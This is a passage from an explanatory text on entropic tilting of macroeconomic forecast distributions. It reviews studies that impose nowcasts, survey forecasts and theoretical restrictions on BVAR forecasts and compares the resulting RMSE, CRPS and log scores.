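The guarantee applies to the joint forecast of all the variables in a draw, so the forecast for an individual variable can still get worse. In the earlier example with an outdated correlation, a correct nowcast for unemployment made the inflation forecast worse. The expected joint log score still rises, because the improvement in the unemployment forecast outweighs the harm to the inflation forecast.

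Every constraint also has to be correct. Suppose the baseline and the truth are both normal with variance 1, but the baseline has mean 0 and the truth has mean 0.5. Tilting to the correct mean gains 0.125. If the forecaster also imposes a standard deviation of 0.5, half the true value, the result is a loss of 0.68. A survey that understates uncertainty can therefore make a forecast worse even if its point forecasts are right on average.

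Targets are usually estimates, and their errors can make the tilted forecast worse. Suppose the model's mean is off by 0.5 and the target is right on average, but with a standard error of 0.8. Tilting all the way to the target lowers the expected log score by about 0.195, while moving only 28 percent of the way raises it by about 0.035. The best fraction depends on the size of the model's own error, which a forecaster can only estimate from past forecasts.

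Even a correct constraint can lower a forecast's average score in a short sample. If the constraint moves the mean of a normal forecast by half a standard deviation, it lowers the log score in about 40 percent of quarters. Over 16 independent quarters, the tilted forecast still has a lower average score than the original about 16 percent of the time. The expected gain would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level only after about 61 independent quarters.

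Tilting can also run into numerical problems. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Density Forecast of Financial Returns Using Decomposition and Maximum Entropy*, found that the function a computer minimises to get γ can be nearly flat over a wide range. The search may then stop too early and produce a negative K. The exact solution cannot have a negative K, so a negative value is a sign that the search has failed.

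Finally, the result applies only to the log score. In the earlier example with five draws at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent growth, suppose the true probability is 40 percent that growth will be 0 and 60 percent that it will be 4 percent. A forecaster learns, correctly, that the chance of zero growth is 40 percent and tilts the forecast to match. The draw at 0 now has a weight of 40 percent, and the other four have 15 percent each.

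| Expected accuracy | Baseline | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.61 | −1.50 |
| RMSE (lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 1.20 | 1.28 |

The log score improves as expected, but the other two measures get worse. Tilting took the extra probability for zero growth equally from all the other draws, including the one at 4 percent, which already had too little. The mean forecast fell from 2 to 1.5, further from the true mean of 2.4.

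The scores can also disagree in the opposite direction. When Paredes (2022) tilted a combined model forecast of euro-area GDP four quarters ahead to the mean and variance of a survey, the CRPS improved by about 3 percent, but the log score fell by between 0.4 and 0.5. A variance target that is too small would produce this pattern, since the log score penalizes confident misses heavily. Tilting to the mean alone improved both scores.

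### Can economic theory supply good targets?

Nowcasts and surveys are the most common sources of targets, but a constraint can also come from economic theory. Giacomini and Ragusa were interested in conditions that restrict future outcomes without providing a full forecasting model. Their main example is the Euler equation, which describes how a household divides its spending between now and later. It requires

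β × (consumption growth factor)^(−α) × (real return factor)

to equal 1 on average. A growth factor of 1.02 means growth of 2 percent. The number β measures patience, and α measures how strongly the household dislikes risk and uneven consumption. If consumption is expected to grow quickly, the household will want to borrow against its future income, and the real return has to be high enough to discourage it.

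The working paper *Incorporating theoretical restrictions into forecasting by projection methods* (Giacomini and Ragusa, 2011) applied this condition to forecasts from two BVARs, one with five variables and one with 25, using US data for 1959 to 2008. Giacomini and Ragusa re-estimated both models on a moving window of 80 quarters, which left a little over 100 forecasts at each horizon. They set β to 0.96 and tried several values of α. Before tilting, they tested the condition against the data and could not reject it at the 5 percent level, though this does not show that it is true.

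To compare log scores, they used a test that Giacomini had developed with Gianni Amisano. It averages the difference between the two forecasts' log scores across periods and divides that average by a measure of sampling noise. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. For point forecasts they used a similar test by Giacomini and Halbert White. *Economic theory and forecasting* (Giacomini, 2015) explains that this test compares the forecasts as people actually make them, including the error in their estimated coefficients. The test is meant to show whether imposing a theory improves forecasts, not whether the theory is true, since a valid restriction may fail to improve them and one that is only roughly right may succeed.

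In the five-variable model, tilting to the Euler equation cut the mean squared error of the next quarter's consumer price forecast to between a tenth and an eighth of its original size. This was the model's only significant improvement in a point forecast. Most other errors barely changed. The error for next quarter's consumption, which the equation restricts directly, rose by between 5 and 47 percent depending on α, though not significantly. The log score of the whole forecast did not change significantly either.

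In the 25-variable model, the gain for consumer prices disappeared. Giacomini and Ragusa suggest that the larger model already contained enough information about economic activity to forecast inflation well. If so, the large gain in the small model came partly from a poor baseline. But the larger model's error for consumption four quarters ahead fell by 25 to 38 percent, and its log scores improved significantly at every horizon from four to eight quarters, with test statistics between 2.7 and 4.4. One quarter ahead, the log scores were worse in all five tests, significantly so in one (−2.02).

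The published article used a different application, which Giacomini later summarised. The baseline was a BVAR with 22 variables, and the Euler equation used the return on a broad stock portfolio, with β = 0.999 and α = 0.6. From 1980 to 2009, imposing the equation improved the forecast distributions and also the point forecasts of stock returns. For the first quarter of 1988, tilting also moved the GDP forecast closer to the actual figure, although GDP does not appear in the equation. The article also extends the theorem to conditions that are true but contain estimated parameters.

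### The Taylor rule and the asset-pricing condition

The 2002 working paper by Robertson and colleagues contains two earlier experiments with theory, one of which went well and the other badly. The first used a Taylor rule, a formula that links the central bank's policy rate to inflation and output. Their version sets the rate at

2.5 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 1.5) + 0.5 × output gap,

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 3 percent and an output gap of 1 percent, the rule gives a policy rate of 6.75 percent. Robertson and colleagues took forecasts from a three-variable model and tilted them so that the expected policy rate followed the rule in each of the next eight quarters. They did this at 16 forecast dates, from the start of 1994 to the end of 1997.

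The second experiment imposed the Euler equation on a model of consumption growth and the real return on three-month Treasury bills, with β = 0.96 and α = 2. It covered 20 forecast dates from 1995 to 1999. Robertson and colleagues thought the condition was more likely to hold in the long run than from one quarter to the next, so they imposed it only on the eighth quarter. The table gives the RMSE of the tilted forecasts divided by that of the baseline forecasts, so values below 1 mean tilting reduced the error.

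| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taylor rule** | | | | | | |
| Policy rate | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Inflation | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Output gap | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Asset-pricing condition** | | | | | | |
| Consumption | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Real return | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.05 | 1.88 |

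Tilting to the Taylor rule cut the RMSE of policy rate forecasts by up to 32 percent. It made inflation forecasts 8 to 10 percent worse over the first two quarters but better from the fourth quarter onward. Without the rule, the model tended to predict policy rates that were too low and inflation that was too high, and it captured the rate increases of 1994 less well. These results are encouraging, but the 16 forecast dates fall within four years and cover roughly one episode of monetary policy. The longer forecasts also overlap, so their errors are not independent, and the paper reports no significance tests.

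The asset-pricing condition roughly doubled the errors at eight quarters, and a simple calculation suggests that it required too high a real return. Over one year and without uncertainty, the condition requires a real return of 1.02²/0.96 − 1, or about 8.4 percent, when consumption grows by 2 percent. Treasury bills paid far less than that in the 1990s, so tilting had to raise the forecast for the real return and lower the one for consumption growth, and both changes were mistakes. With the parameters from the 2014 article, the same calculation gives a real return of only about 1.3 percent.

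The parameters cannot be the whole explanation. Giacomini and Ragusa's working paper also tried β = 0.96 and α = 2, and with its 25-variable model the squared error for consumption four quarters ahead fell by 37 percent. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, the RMSE at the same horizon rose by 61 percent. The two studies also used different assets, periods and baseline models, and imposed the condition at different horizons.

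### Does a large distortion warn of a bad constraint?

The asset-pricing condition distorted the forecasts severely. At the eighth quarter, where Robertson and colleagues imposed it, the 10,000 draws were equivalent to only about 400 to 500 equally weighted ones. Under the Taylor rule, they were equivalent to about 4,500 on average. However, a large tilt alone is not enough reason for a forecaster to reject a constraint.

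Robertson and colleagues found that the size of the distortion was an unreliable guide. They wrote that large distortions "may or may not be associated with improved forecast accuracy", while a very small one means that the constraint will make little difference. Tilting to the Taylor rule improved their forecasts overall, even though it left as little as 7 percent of the draws effective at one date. In their experiment with futures prices, the market's forecasts also differed most from the model's when interest rates were rising in 1994 and 1995, and the market's forecasts were right.

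Relative entropy measures how much the model and the outside source disagree, but it can't be used to tell which of them is right. In the normal example with a true mean of 1, targets of 1 and −1 both have a relative entropy of 0.5. By the formula for the expected gain, the first target raises the expected log score by 0.5 and the second lowers it by 1.5.

Lee and colleagues interpret the disagreement in the opposite way, taking a large relative entropy as a sign that the baseline model is misspecified. This is reasonable in their case because their constraint sets the expected daily stock return equal to its historical average, a forecast that other researchers have found very hard to beat. The asset-pricing condition had no such record, and Robertson and colleagues note that it usually fits past data poorly for plausible values of β and α. When they searched for the value of α that would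 distort the forecasts least, they got −0.375, which describes a household that enjoys risk. Choosing a constraint because it needs little tilting can therefore lead to an implausible economic assumption.

A large distortion is still a good reason to investigate. The forecaster can look for a recent event, such as a change in monetary policy, that is reflected in the outside information but not in the model. Past forecasts provide a more direct check. For each one, the forecaster calculates the actual change in the log score, which is K plus γ times the outcome minus the target, or K + γ(outcome − target), and averages these changes. This requires no estimate of the forecast density, but it does require a long record. With only 16 or 20 dates, the average will usually reveal a disastrous constraint but often fail to reveal a moderately useful one.

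## How much do nowcasts improve macroeconomic forecasts?

Nowcasts have a better record as tilting targets than economic theory does. Most of the evidence comes from Krueger and colleagues, who tilted a model's forecasts toward nowcasts over 25 years of US data. The figures here are from their 2014 working paper, which was published in a journal in 2017.

### How the test worked

Krueger and colleagues estimated their four-variable BVAR in each of the 100 quarters from the third quarter of 1988 to the second quarter of 2013, using data available around the middle of the quarter. Each time, they forecast that quarter and the next four. Statistical agencies revise growth and inflation figures for years, and the researchers counted the second available estimate as the outcome.

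They took nowcasts from two sources. One was the median response to the US SPF. The other was a set of small models, one for each variable, that use monthly or daily data:

- The growth model uses the previous quarter's growth, together with employment growth and an index of manufacturing production for the first month of the current quarter.
- The inflation model uses five monthly price indexes, including those for food, energy and new houses.
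- The unemployment nowcast averages the published rate for the first month with forecasts for the other two.
- The Treasury bill nowcast does the same, and its forecasts use market rates up to the 15th of the second month.

Krueger and colleagues tried four kinds of tilt with each source. They imposed either the nowcast's mean alone or its mean and variance, either for one variable at a time or for all four together.

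### Point forecasts

Tilting sets the mean forecast for the current quarter equal to the nowcast, so accuracy in that quarter depends only on the nowcast's accuracy. Later quarters are a better test of tilting because their accuracy also depends on how the model's draws link them to the current quarter. The table shows the RMSE after tilting one variable's mean, divided by the baseline RMSE. Values below 1 mean tilting reduced the error.

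| Variable and source of nowcast | Current quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, survey | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Growth, model | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Unemployment, survey | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment, model | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Inflation, survey | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
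| Inflation, model | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Treasury bill rate, survey | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Treasury bill rate, model | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Tilting to the survey nowcast cut the RMSE of growth forecasts for the current quarter from 2.396 to 1.591. The gain was about 5 percent in each of the next two quarters and then disappeared. This fading matters for central banks because they often report growth over four quarters. Tilting cut the RMSE by 18 percent for average growth over the current quarter and the next three, but by only 3 percent when the four-quarter period started one quarter later.

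The gains lasted longer for the two persistent variables, the Treasury bill rate and unemployment. With the model nowcast, the RMSE for the Treasury bill rate fell from 1.060 to 0.820 two quarters after the current one, and from 1.594 to 1.428 four quarters after it. Both improvements were significant at the 1 percent level. The gains for unemployment were larger in percentage terms but less certain. The model nowcast reduced the next quarter's RMSE from 0.463 to 0.255, but this was not significant at the 5 percent level. Before 2008, the reduction was smaller, from 0.274 to 0.192, but it was significant. A few very large errors during the recession probably made the full-sample comparison noisier.

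The survey gave better nowcasts of growth and inflation, while the small models gave better nowcasts of unemployment and the Treasury bill rate. Timing explains part of the models' advantage for the Treasury bill rate. For most of the period, survey respondents typically had information only up to the first week of the quarter's second month, while the models used rates up to the 15th of that month. By then, about half of the quarter's daily rates are known.

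The financial crisis also had a large effect on the results for growth. Krueger and colleagues report RMSEs for the whole sample and for the 78 quarters before 2008, so we can calculate the RMSEs for the other 22 quarters.

| RMSE for current-quarter growth | Before 2008 | 2008 to mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline BVAR | 1.97 | 3.51 |
| Model nowcast | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| Survey nowcast | 1.58 | 1.63 |

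The survey was almost as accurate after 2007 as before, while the BVAR's errors grew by more than 75 percent. Tilting to the survey therefore reduced the RMSE by about 20 percent in the earlier period and by more than half in the later one.

### A nowcast that made inflation forecasts worse

Krueger and colleagues wrote that tilting to either kind of nowcast improved forecasts for the next two quarters "in all cases". Their results support this for the survey nowcasts, where all four kinds of tilt improved both the RMSE and the CRPS for every variable in those quarters.

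Tilting to the mean of the model nowcast for inflation made the inflation forecasts less accurate, because the small model that produced the nowcast was less accurate than the BVAR. The RMSE rose from 0.939 to 0.985 in the current quarter, from 0.997 to 1.024 in the next quarter, and from 1.016 to 1.053 in the one after that. These increases were small and not statistically significant. But tilting to the means and variances of the model nowcasts for all four variables raised the inflation RMSE two quarters ahead to 1.078, an increase that was significant at the 5 percent level. Joint tilting to the model nowcasts' means also worsened the growth forecast for that quarter.

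The inflation model reduced forecast accuracy mostly after 2007. Before then, its nowcasts were slightly more accurate than the BVAR's, with an RMSE of 0.861 against 0.877. From 2008 on, the published figures imply an RMSE of about 1.33 for the nowcasts and 1.13 for the BVAR. Even before 2008, tilting to the more accurate nowcast raised the next quarter's RMSE from 0.997 to 1.023. A slightly better nowcast does not guarantee better forecasts for later quarters, so forecasters should check the accuracy of those quarters separately.

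The 2017 article by Krueger and colleagues still says that tilting "systematically improves" point and density forecasts. That is a fair summary of the results with survey nowcasts, but too strong for the study as a whole.

### What the variance constraint adds

Constraining only the mean leaves the spread of the current-quarter forecast close to the baseline's, even when the nowcast is much more precise. The next table compares tilting to the survey's mean with tilting to its mean and variance, one variable at a time. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the forecast's central 70 percent interval, so it should be close to 70 percent.

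| | Baseline CRPS | CRPS, mean only | CRPS, mean and variance | Coverage, mean only | Coverage, mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current quarter** | | | | | |
| Growth | 1.277 | 0.966 | 0.907 | 87% | 71% |
| Unemployment | 0.117 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 86% | 75% |
| Inflation | 0.541 | 0.470 | 0.464 | 78% | 70% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.214 | 0.154 | 0.070 | 96% | 81% |
| **Four quarters later** | | | | | |
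| Growth | 1.399 | 1.409 | 1.408 | 66% | 66% |
| Unemployment | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.507 | 65% | 60% |
| Inflation | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.673 | 71% | 69% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.973 | 0.898 | 0.875 | 49% | 44% |

Tilting to the variance as well as the mean improved forecasts of the Treasury bill rate the most. When only the mean was used, the 70 percent interval for the current quarter was about 1 percentage point wide, although the survey's RMSE was only 0.13 points. The interval was much too wide, containing the outcome 96 percent of the time. Adding the variance narrowed it to 0.3 points and cut the CRPS from 0.154 to 0.070. It also brought coverage for current-quarter growth and inflation almost exactly to the intended 70 percent.

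Four quarters ahead, the interval for the Treasury bill rate was already too narrow when only the mean was constrained, containing the outcome just 49 percent of the time. Constraining the variance as well made it narrower still, and coverage fell to 44 percent. The CRPS still improved slightly, from 0.898 to 0.875, because it rewards narrow forecasts as well as penalising misses. A bank that uses the interval to judge how far interest rates might move would care more about the misses.

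Krueger and colleagues also measured the survey's uncertainty by the spread of respondents' forecasts instead of by past errors, and got very similar results in their sample. The two measures can differ a lot in a sudden crisis, because disagreement can rise as soon as the news arrives, while past errors don't reflect new risks. But disagreement can also understate uncertainty, since respondents may agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

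### Do surveys still help a better model?

Part of the gain in these results arises because the baseline uses no data for the current quarter. A harder question is whether surveys add anything to a model that already uses monthly data.

Çakmaklı and Demircan (2020), in *Using Survey Information for Improving the Density Nowcasting of US GDP*, started from a model of this kind, which extracts a common movement from 17 economic series and uses it to forecast GDP growth. They added equations in which the US SPF's average forecast equals the model's forecast plus an error, rather than using tilting. The survey then affects the estimates of the model itself, and the forecast need not match the survey exactly.

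Adding the survey's average forecasts improved accuracy even with this stronger baseline, and adding the respondents' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty improved it further. Only the versions that included disagreement performed well enough in the tails of the growth distribution. These results show that the survey contains useful information beyond the monthly data, but not that tilting is the best way to use it.

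Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2022), in *What Is the Predictive Value of SPF Point and Density Forecasts?*, also used a stronger baseline, a model built from the survey's own point forecasts. When they used tilting to add the probabilities that respondents gave for ranges of outcomes, accuracy improved only in some periods.

### Evidence up to 2025

Clark and Mertens provide the longest recent test, with forecasts made from 1996 to 2025. They tilted a BVAR to the US SPF's histograms for calendar years instead of to nowcasts for a single quarter. Histograms were available for growth throughout, for core inflation (which excludes food and energy) from 2007, and for unemployment from 2009. To match several histograms at once, they adjusted the weights to fit each one in turn and repeated this until all of them fitted.

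Tilting cut the RMSE for the current quarter by 40 percent for growth and 48 percent for unemployment. In the next quarter, the RMSE for growth was 1 percent higher than without tilting, while the RMSE for unemployment was still 29 percent lower. This matches the earlier pattern, in which news about growth fades faster than news about unemployment. But the CRPS for next quarter's growth improved by 7 percent, so the histograms made the distribution more accurate without improving its mean.

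The 40 percent cut for growth is surprising, because a calendar-year histogram gives only imprecise information about one quarter. The survey defines a year's growth as the change in average GDP from the year before. In the fourth quarter, when estimates for the first three quarters are already available, raising GDP by 0.4 percent (about 1.6 points of quarterly growth at an annual rate) adds only 0.1 points to the year's growth. Such a difference is barely visible in a histogram with ranges a percentage point or more wide, though a collapse in output can be.

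Consistent with this, the gains came mostly from the years around the 2007–2009 recession and from the outbreak of the pandemic in 2020. The large reduction in the RMSE for current-quarter growth was not statistically significant, as one would expect if a few quarters accounted for much of it. However, Clark and Mertens report very similar results for a sample ending before the pandemic, so 2020 alone cannot explain the average gains.

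In the first quarter of 2009, survey respondents gave an 89 percent probability that GDP would fall that year, while the BVAR was much more optimistic. Tilting lowered the growth forecast and raised the unemployment forecast, even though the survey did not yet publish unemployment histograms.

In the calm decade from 1996 to 2006, the survey's histograms for growth in the current and next year were about 20 to 30 percent less accurate than the BVAR's own forecasts, according to a score similar to the CRPS. Tilting therefore replaced the BVAR's probabilities with worse ones in those years. After the recession began, the histograms were about 50 to 60 percent more accurate than the BVAR's forecasts.

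Clark and Mertens also tested how much of the histogram a forecaster needs. Tilting to the medians alone raised the RMSE for current-quarter growth by 55 percent. Adding the 15th and 85th percentiles turned this into a 35 percent reduction, close to the result with the full histograms. One likely reason for the increase with medians alone is that a median constraint can move half the probability to draws beyond the median without limiting how far out those draws lie, and some were extreme because the baseline had fat tails. The medians were also rough, since Clark and Mertens used the midpoint of whichever range contained the median. The result is therefore not evidence against using a survey's point nowcast as a mean, which worked well for Krueger and colleagues.

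### What the pandemic did to the method

The pandemic strengthened the case for using outside information. In the second quarter of 2020, Çakmaklı and Demircan's model without the survey predicted a much milder downturn than the one that occurred, even though it used monthly data, while the survey's average forecast was quite accurate. Adding the survey clearly improved the point forecast and the forecast distribution in the first half of that year.

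But the pandemic also made the models that tilting relies on less reliable. Bobeica and Hartwig (2023), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling*, found that the pandemic data strongly affected the estimated parameters of a vector autoregression for the euro area and led to some implausible projections. Tilting cannot fix this, because it only reweights draws from the same model.

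Two extreme quarters can reverse an estimated relationship. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster has 200 quarters of growth data with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a one-point fall in growth typically lowers the next quarter's growth by 0.3 points. Growth then falls to 30 points below its average, rises to 30 points above it in the next quarter and returns to average. Ordinary least squares would now estimate that a one-point fall raises the next quarter's growth by 0.1 points. A forecaster who tilts toward a weak nowcast would therefore revise the next quarter's forecast in the wrong direction, even if the nowcast were perfect and the usual relationship had returned.

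As a remedy, Bobeica and Hartwig let the model's shocks have fatter tails than a normal distribution. An extreme quarter then looks more like a rare large shock and has less influence on the estimated coefficients. This improved the forecasts, but the sizeable gains during the pandemic came from adding outside information. Theirs is one of the studies that tilted forecasts to the European Central Bank's survey.

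Clark and Mertens used a baseline with similar protection. Its shocks have fat tails, and each variable can have a rare outlier, a shock 2 to 20 times its usual size. Their prior was that such outliers occur about once every ten years. The fat tails and outliers also help tilting by giving it more extreme draws to reweight.

The pandemic also makes it harder to choose a target for the variance. With a window of 20 past quarterly errors, a forecaster in early 2020 would have relied on errors from calm years and set the variance too low. Afterwards, the same method could set it too high, because a large error stays in the window for five years even if the survey becomes reliable again sooner. If 19 errors are 1.5 points each and one is 10 points, the estimated standard deviation is about 2.7, compared with 1.5 without the large error.

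Histograms avoid this problem because respondents state their uncertainty directly, but the survey's organisers sharply widened the ranges offered for unemployment during the pandemic and narrowed them a few years later. In the second quarter of 2021, respondents put a 51 percent probability on growth of 4 to 6.9 percent for the year, 24 percent on 7 to 9.9 percent and 16 percent on 2.5 to 3.9 percent. Tilting to these figures and the other histograms gave the forecasts for growth and unemployment two peaks, which may only reflect the boundaries between ranges.

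Clark and Mertens found no benefit from tilting to the histograms in ordinary times. From about 2014 until the pandemic, the untilted BVAR was on balance more accurate. A forecaster might therefore consider tilting only when the survey and the model disagree strongly. Relative entropy was small and stable from 1996 to 2006, then rose around the financial crisis and again in 2020, when tilting also helped most. This rule would have done well in the sample, which contains only two major crises, but a forecaster in 1996 would not have known where to set the threshold.

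## What do survey forecasts for longer horizons add?

A nowcast for growth improves forecasts for only about two quarters, so it does little to correct a model's errors over the next three years. Errors that far ahead often come from the long-run averages built into the model. A vector autoregression with fixed coefficients predicts that each variable will drift back to roughly its average over the estimation sample. If that average is out of date, the forecasts get worse at longer horizons.

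Suppose inflation is now 2 percent, it averaged 4 percent in the estimation sample, and the model predicts that a tenth of the remaining gap will close each quarter. Its forecasts are then 2.2 percent for next quarter, 2.7 percent in a year and 3.4 percent in three years. A better nowcast has little effect on the three-year forecast, because only 28 percent of a revision to current inflation remains after 12 quarters. Tallman and Zaman give the example of a US model estimated on data since 1960 that predicts 3.5 percent inflation three years out, which is awkward for a central bank with a lower target.

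Survey respondents know the central bank's inflation target and are aware of slow changes, such as an ageing population, that are not among the model's variables. Their long-run forecasts can therefore serve as estimates of current trends. Other ways to account for these trends are to estimate the model only on recent data or to let its coefficients drift over time. Cogley and colleagues combined drifting coefficients with tilting in their early work on fan charts for British inflation. Later studies tested whether surveys still help when the model is already flexible.

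### Long-run forecasts in a US model

Tallman and Zaman used a BVAR with five variables: growth, consumer price inflation, unemployment, the federal funds rate and a credit spread (the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds over Treasury bonds). To measure what the US SPF's long-run forecasts add, they compared forecasts tilted only to the survey's nowcasts with forecasts tilted to both the nowcasts and the long-run forecasts, for 1994 to 2016. They estimated the model once on data starting in late 1959 and once on data starting in 1985, and repeated the test with a three-variable model whose coefficients change over time.

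They also had to choose the quarter in which each forecast should reach its long-run value. For each variable, they computed ρ, the sum of the model's coefficients on that variable's own past values. They then imposed the survey's figure 1/(1 − ρ) quarters ahead, or five quarters ahead if that was later. For a variable with a ρ of 0.9, this is ten quarters ahead.

The table shows the RMSE with the long-run forecasts divided by the RMSE with nowcasts alone, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

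| Model and variable | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed coefficients, data from 1959** | | | |
| Growth | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Inflation | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Unemployment | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| **Fixed coefficients, data from 1985** | | | |
| Growth | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Inflation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
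| Unemployment | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| **Changing coefficients** | | | |
| Growth | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Tilting improved inflation forecasts most in the model estimated on data from 1959, which include the high inflation of the 1970s. This model was the least accurate without tilting, and tilting cut its RMSE three years ahead by 21 percent, compared with 8 percent when the data started in 1985. The simpler model, once tilted, also forecast inflation three years ahead with an RMSE about 9 percent below that of the more elaborate model with changing coefficients, when the latter used only nowcasts.

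Unemployment forecasts mostly got worse, though not significantly. The rule for choosing the horizon may partly explain this. If a variable closes a tenth of the gap to its long-run value each quarter, 35 percent of the gap remains after ten quarters, and slightly more remains for more persistent variables. The rule therefore makes the forecast reach its long-run value sooner than the model implies. This matters little when unemployment is near its usual level, but after 2008 it was far above that level and fell slowly. From 1994 to 2006, the long-run forecasts never raised the unemployment RMSE by more than 2 percent at the horizons reported.

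With tilting, the forecaster needs only the latest survey. Some other methods model each variable as a deviation from its survey trend, which requires survey data for the whole estimation sample. Tallman and Zaman suggest that policymakers could also tilt a model to their own published long-run views and see how the forecast path changes.

### Survey forecasts one and two years ahead

The European Central Bank's survey covers growth, inflation and unemployment one and two years ahead. Ganics and Odendahl used it to tilt forecasts from a euro-area BVAR of these three variables and a three-month interest rate. They made forecasts in 72 quarters, from 1999 to 2016, with data that began only in 1991. To get a mean and a variance from the survey's histograms, they treated the probability in each range as if it all lay at that range's midpoint.

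After the 2008–2009 recession, euro-area growth stayed below its earlier average, and the BVAR was slow to adjust. The next table gives the average error in its quarterly growth forecasts from mid-2009 on. The errors are actual growth minus the forecast, in percentage points, not annualized, so −0.3 means the forecasts were too high by about 1.2 points a year.

| Quarter being forecast | No tilting | Tilted to one-year growth | Tilted to one- and two-year growth |
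|---|---|---|---|
| Current | −0.27 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 2 later | −0.31 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| 3 later | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 6 later | −0.27 | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| 7 later | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.26 |

Tilting removed most of the bias in the growth forecast, but only as far ahead as the survey reached. The one-year growth figure covers the period up to two quarters after the current one, and the error returned almost to its old size in the third. Adding the two-year figure delayed this return to the seventh quarter. Growth has little persistence, so its forecast goes back to the old average once the constraint ends. The interest rate is persistent, so its correction lasted longer. Imposing both growth figures shrank its average error seven quarters after the current one from −0.76 to −0.09 points.

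The survey was sometimes a worse guide than the model. Before the recession, the BVAR overestimated growth over two years by 0.28 points on average, and tilting to the survey raised this to 0.72. Ganics and Odendahl treat their tests for bias as suggestive because they have fewer than 40 quarters before the crisis and 30 after it.

Over the whole period, tilting to all three variables cut the RMSE by 18 percent for growth over one year and by 9 percent for inflation over one year. The RMSE for growth over two years fell by only 1 percent. The RMSE for the interest rate fell by 7 to 17 percent, depending on the horizon, even though the researchers imposed no survey forecast for it. Much of this improvement came from the inflation forecasts, since tilting to them alone cut the interest rate RMSE by up to 16 percent.

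To check whether these gains arose only because the BVAR was too rigid or too small, Ganics and Odendahl repeated the exercise with a model whose coefficients change over time and with one that has 14 variables. The model with changing coefficients had a smaller growth bias after the recession, but tilting still improved nearly all its forecasts, apart from those for the interest rate at short horizons. Results for the 14-variable model were similar to the original results. The survey's advantage may come from judgement, which most respondents say they use for forecasts a year or more ahead.

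Bańbura, Leiva-León and Menz (2021), in *Do inflation expectations improve model-based inflation forecasts?*, tested a wide range of inflation models for the euro area and its member states. Adding professional forecasters' expectations made the models more accurate on average. The gains were typically not large but were statistically significant in some periods, and both short- and long-term expectations were useful. Their policy brief, *Including inflation expectations helps to improve inflation forecasts of econometric models* (2022), reports that the expectations of households and firms generally did not help, nor did those derived from financial market prices, so a forecaster cannot assume that every survey will make a good target.

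### Tilting compared with discarding draws

Ganics and Odendahl also compared tilting directly with loose conditional forecasting. For the loose version, they kept only the draws within 1.96 survey standard deviations of the survey's mean at both horizons and weighted them equally.

This usually moves the forecast only part of the way to the survey. In the earlier example, the model forecast is normal with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2, and the survey forecast has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The method keeps the draws between −2.96 and 0.96 percent, about 29 percent of the total. Most of these are in the upper half of that range, where the model had put more draws, so their mean is −0.24 and their standard deviation is 0.91. Tilting gives a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The loose forecast is close to the Bayesian answer of −0.4 and 0.9 here,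 but the method doesn't guarantee this.

The table shows how each method changed accuracy when Ganics and Odendahl used the survey forecasts for all three variables. Values are relative to the untilted BVAR, so those below 1 are improvements.

| | RMSE, tilting | RMSE, loose | CRPS, tilting | CRPS, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over one year | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Growth over two years | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
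| Inflation over one year | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Inflation over two years | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment, 3 quarters after the current one | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment, 7 quarters after | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Interest rate, 3 quarters after | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Interest rate, 7 quarters after | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Tilting did better than loose conditioning in almost every row. This makes sense if the survey was much more accurate than the model, because moving all the way to a good target then beats moving part of the way. By the same reasoning, loose conditioning should do better when the information is less useful. Tilting to the unemployment forecasts alone raised the RMSE for quarterly growth by up to 10 percent at longer horizons, while loose conditioning on the same forecasts raised it by no more than 1 percent. Loose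 conditioning also did little for unemployment itself, probably because the survey's range was wide enough to keep most of the model's draws. The comparison therefore favours tilting for this survey and model, but a forecaster with a weaker survey might prefer loose conditioning.

### Are survey respondents too confident?

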